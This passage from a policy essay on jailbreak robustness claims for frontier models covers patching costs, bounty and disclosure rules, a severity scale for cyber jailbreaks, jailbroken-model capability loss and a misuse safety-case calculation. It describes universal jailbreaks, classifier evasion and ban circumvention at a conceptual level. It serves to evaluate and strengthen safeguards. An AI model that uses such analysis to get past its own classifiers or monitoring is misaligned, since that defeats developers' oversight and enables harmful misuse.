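| Cost of the search | $90,000 | $7,500 |
| Days on which a public jailbreak works | 1 in 6 | Every day after the first appears |

Both systems "take 50 hours to jailbreak", but the search costs less than the $10,000 limit of RAND's OC2 tier for one system and falls well within OC3 for the other. One day in six is also within the range Anthropic expected, which was one day in every five to ten, or less.

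The advantage shrinks if the attacker can adapt an old method after each patch. If the first jailbreak takes 50 hours and each replacement takes only five, the total is 105 hours instead of 600 and costs $15,750. The advantage disappears if the attacker can ask every question in the first five days and finish the project without further help. Those five days also have to include the time before the developer discovers the jailbreak, because a patch that takes two days doesn't help much if the attacker has already used the method in secret for six months.

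Recent cases show why a fix needs its own test:

- Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the response after Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding work. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. The delay wasn't purely technical, since the government first had to lift the controls.

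- For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, according to the security company Penligent. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

- After AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. The Decoder reports that AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. The six hours therefore describe a system that OpenAI had since changed, and AISI had no new figure to replace them.

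Account bans are harder to count as a defense because a banned user may come back. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Gleave said anecdotally that everyone he knew in China had an Anthropic account, even though Anthropic had blocked accounts based there. OpenAI can also make GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This may be less likely than a ban to make them look for a new account.

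None of these repairs reaches copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak that works on such a copy keeps working for as long as people use that copy, so a claim that an open-weight model resists jailbreaks shouldn't count patching as a defense.

### How disclosure rules affect what developers learn

A developer can't patch a jailbreak it doesn't know about, and people who find one often have no good way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to do so. To report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher has to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the report against criteria the researcher can't see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from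 their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities.

SpaceXAI directs such reports to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with evidence of step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google prefers feedback tools inside its products because it thinks fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that claim, and Anthropic's experiment with quick fixes supports them for at least some methods. Google's tools also have no place to explain how a jailbreak works, so Google might see a harmful answer without learning how the user got it.

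Non-disclosure agreements help prevent misuse by keeping jailbreaks from being published before the developer has fixed them. But Anthropic's bounty terms forbid disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's cover all findings. A researcher who reports a method to one company may therefore not be free to tell a second company whose model has the same weakness. The first could patch it in five days while the second remained exposed for months. Some skilled people also refuse to sign, which leaves them to publish the method, keep it to themselves or sell it.

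Anthropic has looser rules for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, so it may not attract people who could sell their findings.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that expire after a fix or a limited period, and eventually an independent clearinghouse that passes each report to every affected developer. Software security has had a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but it works only if developers choose to respond. Both writers have reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so they have a stake in these rules. Readers can still easily check their description of the current programmes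 against the companies' published terms.

These rules also affect how to read a developer's record. The statement "We know of no universal jailbreak" is weak evidence of security when it comes from a company with no reporting channel. A company that opens a paid channel may receive ten reports in a month even if its model is as secure as before.

### Dates, assumptions and retest triggers

A tier result needs the dates of the test and the version tested, along with any assumptions that could stop being true. This is how a developer might state them:

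| What the result assumes | Example | When to retest |
|---|---|---|
| The system is unchanged | Model and classifiers as of 20 November 2026 | The developer changes either one, or adds a new product or form of access |
| No working method is in circulation | Searches of named forums and markets found none by that date | Someone publishes or sells one |
| Attackers have limited AI help | The best open-weight model on that date, with $5,000 of computing | A much stronger open-weight model or automated attack appears |
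| The developer patches quickly | Ten days from first known use to a tested fix | A fix takes longer, or an old method works again |
| Outsiders report what they find | A paid channel is open all year | The channel closes, or buyers offer more than the bounty |

Developers already do some of this. In 2025, Anthropic committed to reassessing its safeguards at least once a year and before releasing a significantly different model, putting a model into a new kind of product, or offering new access such as fine-tuning. It also committed to investigating and acting within 30 days if it learned of a change that could seriously weaken its case. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI promises to run automated red-teaming continuously after launch and to retest each reported jailbreak after a fix. For Astra, OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which can catch an old weakness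 that has returned.

The retest doesn't always have to repeat the whole campaign. After a small classifier update, a developer could rerun old jailbreaks and give a few experts several days to adapt them. If a much stronger open-weight model appears, the developer should repeat the test with AI-assisted novices. A published universal jailbreak shows, without a new test, that the claim has failed for anyone who can copy it. The developer should then suspend the claim until it has patched the method and skilled testers have tried to get around the patch.

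A claim also needs an expiry date, because a developer may never hear about a private jailbreak or a new attack tool. A year seems too long when open-weight models can match closed models' cyber abilities within four to seven months. Six months would be a reasonable maximum for a claim about hosted models, and three months would be safer for claims about cyberattacks, where the models and the attackers' tools are changing fastest.

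## Grading a jailbreak after it is found

Suppose a developer has claimed that nobody with a biology degree, $5,000 and 130 hours can find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in its hosted model. A month later, somebody reports a jailbreak. The developer has to decide whether the report refutes the claim, narrows it or falls outside it.

| Reported break | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
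| A tester within the stated limits finds a universal jailbreak in 60 hours | Refutes it |
| The same tester finds one, but it works in only one of the developer's three products | Narrows it to the other two products |
| A specialist team finds one after 600 hours and keeps it private | Falls outside it |
| A tester gets one answer with a prompt that works for nothing else | Falls outside it |

Strictly speaking, a jailbreak that narrows a claim also refutes the original version, which covered all three products. The developer should admit this and publish the narrower claim rather than read the old one more loosely after the fact.

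A jailbreak that falls outside the claim is like a residual vulnerability under the Common Criteria, which doesn't make a product lose its certificate. But if the specialist team later posts its method online, someone with a biology degree can find it with a web search. The jailbreak then falls within the claim, and the claim fails.

Developers need some such category because they can't expect to prevent every break. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, describes a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. If a single successful jailbreak were enough to refute a claim of resistance, no developer could make that claim.

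### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave a small group of trusted partners access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Siddiqui (2026) pointed out in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* that this included US citizens.

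The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

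Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same flaws, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique.

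#### Did the report refute Anthropic's claim?

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic summarised its launch claims that the safeguards greatly reduced the likelihood of misuse for cyberattacks and that thousands of hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected narrow jailbreaks to exist and thought somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring.

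Amazon's finding doesn't contradict that claim if Anthropic's description is accurate, because Anthropic had said to expect narrow jailbreaks. But the claim is also hard to disprove, because it doesn't put a figure on "very expensive". AISI's jailbreaks of Fable 5 took hours for single exchanges and days for longer tasks. Even if one of them were universal, a reader couldn't tell whether a few days of a specialist's time counted as very expensive.

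A claim about what the classifiers block would have been harder to defend. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests as a "safety margin". It described the reported behaviour as a borderline case of this kind, involving only routine defensive work. A few days later, Anthropic published a low-risk list of activities the classifiers should allow and a high-risk list of activities they should block. The low-risk list includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, but Amazon's one exploit demonstration seems to belong on the high-risk list, which includes developing exploits.

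So the report probably refutes the claim that the classifiers block exploit development, but not the claim that the safeguards keep attackers from gaining new abilities. A developer who says its cyber safeguards are strong could mean either one.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a financial interest in resuming sales of its product. The government has not published its reasoning. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI's July test, in which Fable 5's safeguards held, is more independent, but it took place after the new classifier was introduced and used only static attacks.

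Another alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 led to a dispute over what counts as one. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a summary of SecurityWeek's report, Anthropic said the method was not a true jailbreak because it did not get past the separate classifiers that guard high-risk subjects such as bioweapons. That is a good answer if the original claim of resistance covered only those subjects, but a method that defeats the model's refusal training still counts if the claim was that the model refuses harmful requests in general.

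#### What a shared measure would have changed

Anthropic said after the dispute that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks were most urgent, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, as Quartz (2026) also reported.

With a common scale, the two sides would at least have known what they disagreed about. If it was whether weaker models could do the same work, for example, they could have tested several models within days. Anthropic could also have given the government a rating on 12 June instead of calling the vulnerabilities "minor".

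But even with a scale, a government would still have had to decide how severe a jailbreak must be before it withdraws a model. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough, no leading developer could release anything. An official who agreed about the severity could still have thought a precautionary pause was justified, particularly three days after launch, when nobody knew what else the method might get the model to do.

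Less dramatic reports cause similar arguments. FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release, and Gleave has personal contacts at others. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers contest the severity of FAR.AI's findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Without an agreed scale, the developer that has to pay for a fix also makes the final decision on whether it is urgent.

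### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output at the level of a domain expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) | Nothing beyond existing tools (0) |
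| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works on | Many targets or types of attack | A single vulnerability (0) |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Already public, or nearly as easy to find (full score) | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (0) |

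The reviewer adds the four scores and converts the sum into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, taken from ordinary tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

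Scores on the last two axes are higher for easier attacks, while the smart-card scores for discovery and repetition rise with the attacker's effort.

Anthropic also rates a jailbreak's capability gain lower when the model's output is unreliable, because the attacker still has to supply judgement that the model was supposed to replace. For example, if a jailbroken model produces twenty possible vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker needs expertise to pick them out.

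Reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: one particular output is dangerous enough by itself, the developer cannot fix the weakness soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed ones.

This rule stops a company from calculating an embarrassing level and then deciding that the case is less serious, but the company can still choose lower scores to begin with. The temptation is strongest on capability gain, where a zero means the other three scores aren't considered. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the exploit and vulnerabilities in Amazon's report would probably earn that zero. The technique itself might still deserve a higher score, so reviewers would also have to check whether it could find harder vulnerabilities that other models miss.

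### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell to show how the scale depends on existing tools. Log4Shell is a critical flaw in widely used logging software, and it became public in December 2021. The example compares a hypothetical jailbreak used to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool or model could, with one used to find it today, when every scanner detects it.

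The following scores are illustrative rather than Anthropic's own. They assume that the technique works only on this flaw, so breadth is zero.

| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 2 | 2 |
| Result | 9 points | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in both cases. Without the rule that stops scoring at zero capability gain, today's jailbreak would get five points for being fairly easy to obtain and use, even though an attacker would learn nothing from it. In 2021, reviewers could also have justified raising the level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as an example of a dangerous output.

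This is a sensible way to measure uplift, but it means a severity level needs a date and a list of the tools the reviewer used for comparison. A jailbreak could drop from CJS-3 in March to CJS-0 in September because another company had released a model that did the same work without a jailbreak, even if the first developer's safeguards were no better.

It also conflicts with the fixed baselines that OpenAI and Anthropic have used to decide which models need safeguards. A jailbreak would score zero if rival models now provide the same help, even if that help is still dangerous enough to require safeguards under a fixed baseline.

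Reviewers must also decide whether a rival model counts as an existing tool if an attacker has to jailbreak it first. Suppose one technique works on the leading models of five companies. If each company counts the other four jailbroken models as existing tools, all five can report no capability gain, even though the technique gives attackers help they would not otherwise have. Reviewers can avoid this by comparing the help a jailbreak provides only with help available without any jailbreak, as Anthropic did when it tested other models on Amazon's examples.

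### One number or four

Anthropic's scale treats domain skill and jailbreak skill separately. Domain skill falls under capability gain, which depends on whether the output would help a hacking expert or only a novice. Jailbreak skill falls under ease of weaponisation, which depends on how good the user has to be at prompting. Anthropic notes that a jailbreak can be high on one measure and low on the other.

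The sum then hides the difference. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and consider two invented jailbreaks.

| Axis | Private method | Public prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 3 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The private method took specialists months to develop and greatly helps expert hackers. The public prompt gives beginners a little help, and almost anyone can use it. The private method counts against a claim that a model resists well-resourced teams, but not against a claim that it resists novices working alone. The public prompt counts only against the second claim. Both jailbreaks have the same total score and therefore the same initial level. On these assumptions, 70 different combinations of scores add up to 8, not counting those with zero capability gain.

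Adding points across axes is easier to defend if each point represents a multiplication. If one more point on any axis makes a jailbreak twice as serious, for example, then adding points multiplies the factors, much as one might multiply the harm per attack by the number of attackers. This fits Anthropic's intention that the levels rise exponentially. But it requires a point of discoverability to raise seriousness as much as a point of capability gain, and nobody has yet checked either against real harm.

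A single number is still useful. It helps a security team that receives thirty reports over a weekend decide which to fix first. Anthropic plans to use the scale this way, and for the most severe jailbreaks it will start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms their severity. A government can write a rule about CJS-4 more easily than one about hundreds of combinations of scores. A single number also makes it harder for a company to publicise only the axis that looks best.

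The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which inspired Anthropic's proposal, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS is valuable as a common language but that organisations misused it as the main basis for deciding what to fix. A CVSS score used this way doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker can reach the affected machine, or how much the owner depends on that machine. The article cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a decision procedure that uses more of this context.

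Resilient Cyber expects the same trouble with jailbreaks. One technique might work on both a customer-service chatbot and an agent that can change a company's live systems. It would be far more dangerous on the agent, but none of Anthropic's four axes covers what the model has access to. The article suggests that organisations will have to add such details themselves and predicts, based on experience with CVSS, that most won't.

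Its other objection is that AI companies would control the scale used to judge their own models. It recommends giving that role to an established industry body, most naturally OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation is not neutral, but AI companies would still have a conflict of interest if they controlled the scale.

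0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a different scale, which scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors it affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the output is. The reach of the technique that worked on five companies' models would raise its score on 0DIN's scale but not on Anthropic's.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system in November 2026. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to Anthropic's categories. Agreement among the large developers would make ratings easier to compare, but it wouldn't answer Resilient Cyber's objection about who controls the ratings.

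A reasonable compromise is to publish the total together with the four scores behind it. CVSS already has a standard notation for this. The security team could sort its reports by the total, and anyone judging a robustness claim could work out from the separate scores which attackers were able to use the jailbreak.

Severity alone doesn't determine whether a jailbreak refutes a claim. A CJS-4 jailbreak that only a state agency could have developed may fall outside a claim about lone amateurs, at least while it remains secret, while a CJS-1 jailbreak that a beginner found in an hour may refute that claim.

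### Poor answers from a jailbroken model

Developers often also have reason to treat a break as minor because the jailbreak made the model's answers worse. Researchers call this drop in quality the jailbreak tax.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much capability five of Anthropic's models kept under 28 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bounty programme, expert red-teamers at the British and American government institutes, and published research. The researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mostly about biology, with and without a jailbreak. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, because a real attacker would also look for the best one.

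| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of normal accuracy lost | 33.1% | 7.7% |
| Average loss in percentage points | 20.4 | 7.1 |

The weakest model often could not understand the more elaborate jailbreaks at all, while stronger models could follow them and still answer the question. Across all the models, the loss averaged 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least.

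The researchers considered AISI's automated technique the strongest jailbreak against deployed safeguards. It reduced the performance of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking by only 2%. In a test with 25 harmful biology requests on three models with Anthropic's classifiers, 92 to 100% of exchanges that used the technique got past the classifier. Versions that evaded the classifier better did not produce worse answers, so a developer can't assume that stronger classifiers will force attackers to accept poorer help.

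The study has limits as evidence about real misuse. Guessing yields 25% on four-option questions, so a fall from 80% to 60% removes 36% of the model's advantage over guessing, although the score itself falls by only a quarter. An attacker without an answer key also couldn't be sure which of the ten ways of asking worked best. Biological projects involve long tasks as well as short questions. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average.

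Even small losses can matter to someone who needs many correct answers. Suppose a model is normally right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and the attacker can't spot them. These are the chances that every answer is right:

| | No loss | 2% loss | 7.7% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 answers needed | 86% | 81% | 67% |
| 40 answers needed | 13% | 6% | 0.5% |

A trained biologist with three questions would hardly notice a 7.7% loss of capability. An untrained person who needs 40 correct answers would be about 25 times less likely to get them all, although checking answers or asking again would recover some of the difference. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks causing a meaningful loss of capability when they argue that a leading model is safe. That advice is right for attackers who need only a little help or who have the best jailbreaks. The loss may still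 offer some protection against long projects that use ordinary jailbreaks, but a developer would have to measure it on long tasks.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on how the jailbroken model compares with the best model the attacker could use without one. A reviewer who compares it with the same model working normally may find it noticeably worse and score the gain too low. In the study, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking outperformed a normal Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks. If Sonnet 4.5 were the best model an attacker could otherwise use, the jailbreak would offer a real gain even though it made Opus 4.6 worse.

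A low grade for poor output should apply only to the model the reviewer tested, because the same jailbreak may produce much better answers from the developer's next model if it still gets past the safeguards. The developer should try several ways of asking before closing a report as harmless, and should keep the jailbreak to run again on each stronger model.

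## Writing a tiered claim and checking one

A developer can compare a reported jailbreak with its own claim only if the claim is specific enough. The claim must include seven items for an outsider to be able to test it.

| Item | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| System and access route | The model and classifier versions, the products covered, and any customers left out |
| Harm and success criterion | The kind of harm, and what an attacker must extract before the safeguards count as broken |
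| Attacker | A number or checkable fact for each of the seven attacker properties |
| Period | A start date, an expiry date, and events that end the claim early |
| Evidence | Who tested, for how long, under what conditions, and what they found |
| Remaining uncertainty | What the tests could have missed, with a number where possible |
| Refutation | An observation that would prove the claim false |

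It helps to start with the last item, the observation that would prove the claim wrong. A developer that can't think of one has probably left another item vague.

AI developers have a precedent for this kind of fixed form in STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities that starts with chemistry and biology benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts on it from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM covers what a model can do, so a robustness claim needs extra items on the attacker and on what would refute the claim.

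### From a vague sentence to a full claim

Suppose a company publishes this sentence about its chatbot, Example-4:

> Example-4 is highly robust to jailbreaks, even by sophisticated attackers.

The company and all the numbers below are invented, though the numbers are realistic. The company could rewrite its sentence in seven steps.

1. System. The company names the version of 20 November 2026 and two access routes, the chat app and the standard programming interface. It leaves out a few biology customers whose requests skip the classifiers, because nobody tested that route.

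2. Harm. "Jailbreaks" becomes "universal jailbreaks for biological weapons", meaning one method that gets usable answers to at least 30 of 40 test questions. A usable answer has at least half the relevant detail that the model gives without safeguards. The company's engineers never see the questions, so they can't tune the classifiers to them. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, takes a similar precaution by giving developers only summary statistics.

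3. Attacker. "Sophisticated" becomes the lone attacker from the earlier test plan, who has a biology degree, two previous jailbreaks, $5,000, 130 hours and 20 accounts. The company adds that this person may use any open-weight model available on 20 November.

4. Period. The claim lasts six months, and ends sooner if the company changes the model or weakens the safeguards.

5. Evidence. The company hired 30 people who fitted the description and paid each of them for 130 hours. It compressed the work into four weeks, because at ten hours a week the test would have taken three months. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The best method worked on 17 of the 40 questions.

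6. Uncertainty. Thirty failures leave room for a success rate of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, with 95% confidence. A real attacker could also use techniques published after the four weeks of testing.

7. Refutation. One success within the limits is enough.

The full claim then reads:

> Until 20 May 2027, nobody within the limits below can find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in Example-4, through the chat app or the standard programming interface, with the model and safeguards of 20 November 2026. A universal jailbreak is one method that gets usable answers to at least 30 of 40 private test questions. The claim lapses if the developer changes the model or weakens the safeguards. The attacker works alone, has jailbroken two earlier models, and has a biology degree but no laboratory experience or laboratory in which to test answers. The attacker has read everything published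 about the safeguards and has 130 hours, $5,000, 20 accounts and any open-weight model available on 20 November 2026. Thirty paid testers who fitted this description each worked for 130 hours, with account bans in force, and found no universal jailbreak. This result is compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5% among similar people. The tests did not cover teams, customers exempt from the classifiers, attackers who need only a few answers, or techniques published after testing. One success within these limits, or a published method that such a person could copy, refutes the claim.

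The company could have claimed that fewer than 10% of such attackers would succeed. That is closer to what the test showed, but much harder to refute. If the true rate were exactly 10%, six or more of 30 new testers would succeed about 7% of the time, so an outside laboratory repeating the test would need at least seven successes to reject the claim at the usual 5% level. The stricter wording is more useful because one attacker who succeeds can share the method with everyone, even though the stricter claim is more likely to be wrong.

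Better evidence is expensive. At $100 an hour plus $5,000 in expenses, each tester costs $18,000, and the whole test costs $540,000. To bring the upper limit below 1%, the company would need 299 testers, all of whom fail, which would cost about $5.4 million.

### What remains when the tests were weaker

If each of the 30 testers had worked for only 65 hours, the company would have to change the attacker's limit to match:

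> Nobody within the limits above, but with 65 hours instead of 130, can find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in Example-4.

The 9.5% limit would stay the same because it depends on the number of testers, not their hours, so a reader who looked only at that percentage would miss the difference.

To keep the 130-hour figure, the company would have to assume something about the half of the work that nobody did, such as that the chance of success is the same in every hour. Under that assumption, 1,950 hours without a success limit the chance over 130 hours to 18%. But testers learn as they go, so the chance per hour may rise, and then 18% would be too low.

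The claim shrinks much more if the company ran only static attacks:

> On 20 November 2026, none of 1,500 fixed combinations of published techniques worked as a universal jailbreak for biological weapons on Example-4 through the standard programming interface. Nobody adapted an attack to the safeguards.

The claim no longer includes the attacker's skill, hours or accounts, because the test provides no evidence about them. Anyone can refute it by rerunning the same combinations on the same version and finding one that works. At most, the result suggests that Example-4 would stop somebody who reuses published techniques and gives up when they fail, but it doesn't establish the minimum resources needed for a jailbreak.

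### A separate claim for each deployment

Example-4's developer would need another claim for the customers it exempts from the classifiers. In June 2026, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research nonprofit GovAI, recommended that developers judge whether safeguards are adequate separately for each major deployment configuration, not once per model.

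SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared several variants of the same underlying OpenAI model. One early variant, with its biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. A claim about "GPT-6.2 Astra" based on the production variants would therefore have been wrong for anyone using the model without classifiers. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test even with the classifiers off. These results are refusal rates, so they don't show how long a skilled attacker would need to get past the safeguards.

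GovAI makes seven recommendations. It wants developers to use shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk, and to report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterward. It also wants them to report how often the safeguards block harmless requests, which would be a sensible addition to the evidence in a robustness claim. GovAI also recommends trusted access for vetted scientists, with extra oversight to make up for any restrictions that developers relax.

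GovAI also proposes a preliminary framework for combining results into "safeguard levels". Most current tests focus on the model's own safeguards and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. Evaluators would instead answer questions about all three, then combine the answers to judge whether a deployment's safeguards are adequate against different threat actors. The same chatbot's safeguards could be adequate against a lone novice and inadequate against a funded team, so evaluators would have to name the attacker as well as the deployment when they report a level.

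Adding up scores for each layer of defense would hide differences that matter, as it does with jailbreak severity scores. A product with strong classifiers and no account checks could get the same total as one with moderate versions of both, but an attacker who relies on opening many accounts would much prefer to attack the first. Evaluators could avoid this by working out which layers each attacker has to get past.

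### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

Even a well-tested claim doesn't establish that 130 hours is enough to prevent harm. The UK AI Security Institute and several collaborators have proposed a way to decide, which they describe as one of several. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), the full paper, describes a hypothetical developer that uses red-teaming results to estimate how much harm its AI assistant would add.

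The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses this definition for arguments about misuse. In the institute's example, the main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't increase expected large-scale harm above a threshold the developer has chosen.

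#### The inputs

The example covers novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer needs seven inputs.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts a year, *a* | Expert judgement |
| Damage from each success, *D* | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers are willing to work | Expert judgement |
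| Chance of success after a given time without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| The same chance with an unguarded assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| Harmful requests a novice would make in a given time, *Q* | Experts, using the same tests |
| Extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards, *E*(*r*) | Red-teaming |

For the last input, the developer records how many requests each red-teamer has completed after each hour, with partial credit for partial answers. So Example-4's developer would have to publish more than "no universal jailbreak in 130 hours". The result from the tester who got 17 answers is also useful, especially if the developer recorded when each answer came.

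The red team needs at least the resources a novice would have, including other AI models, a cash budget and access to black markets. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring contractors with proven jailbreak skill, paying them a wage plus a bonus for success, and making sure they own no shares in the developer. The developer tests bans separately, so it increases each red-teamer's total time by however long real bans would have delayed them.

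The argument works only if red-teamers are more competent on average than novices. Even if they are, one unusually good novice could find a universal jailbreak and publish it. The proposed remedy is to keep testing after launch and let the red team search for, or buy, whatever real attackers can obtain.

#### The calculation and its output

The expected annual damage is *a* × *D* × the average chance of success, where the average takes account of how long different attackers will work. The safeguards enter as a delay. If *u*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t* with an unguarded assistant, and *s*(*t*) is the chance with safeguards, then

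*s*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*)

An attacker who has received *r* answers has made the same progress in either case, but has spent *E*(*r*) longer if the safeguards are on. (The paper's formula for risk without the assistant uses the unguarded assistant's success curve. This appears to be a slip, since the paper defines a separate curve for that case.)

In an invented example, a novice makes ten requests a week, and each takes eight hours to get past the safeguards. That adds 80 hours, or two 40-hour weeks, so each week of progress takes three weeks.

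| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success, no assistant | Success, unguarded assistant | Success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 36 weeks | 20% | 0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| Average | | 0.075% | 1.35% | 0.23% |

With ten attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the expected damage is $7.5 million a year without the assistant, $135 million with the assistant but no safeguards, and $23 million with the assistant and its safeguards. The model's output is the expected damage that the assistant with safeguards adds, or $15.5 million a year. If the developer's threshold is $20 million, it can release the assistant with those safeguards.

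If getting past the safeguards takes only four hours per request, the attacker progresses half as fast as with the unguarded assistant instead of a third as fast. If an attacker with an unguarded assistant has a 0.3% chance of success after six weeks and a 2% chance after 18 weeks, the added damage then rises to $41.5 million, and the developer fails its own test. Red-teaming that overestimated the effort by a factor of two would have led to the wrong decision.

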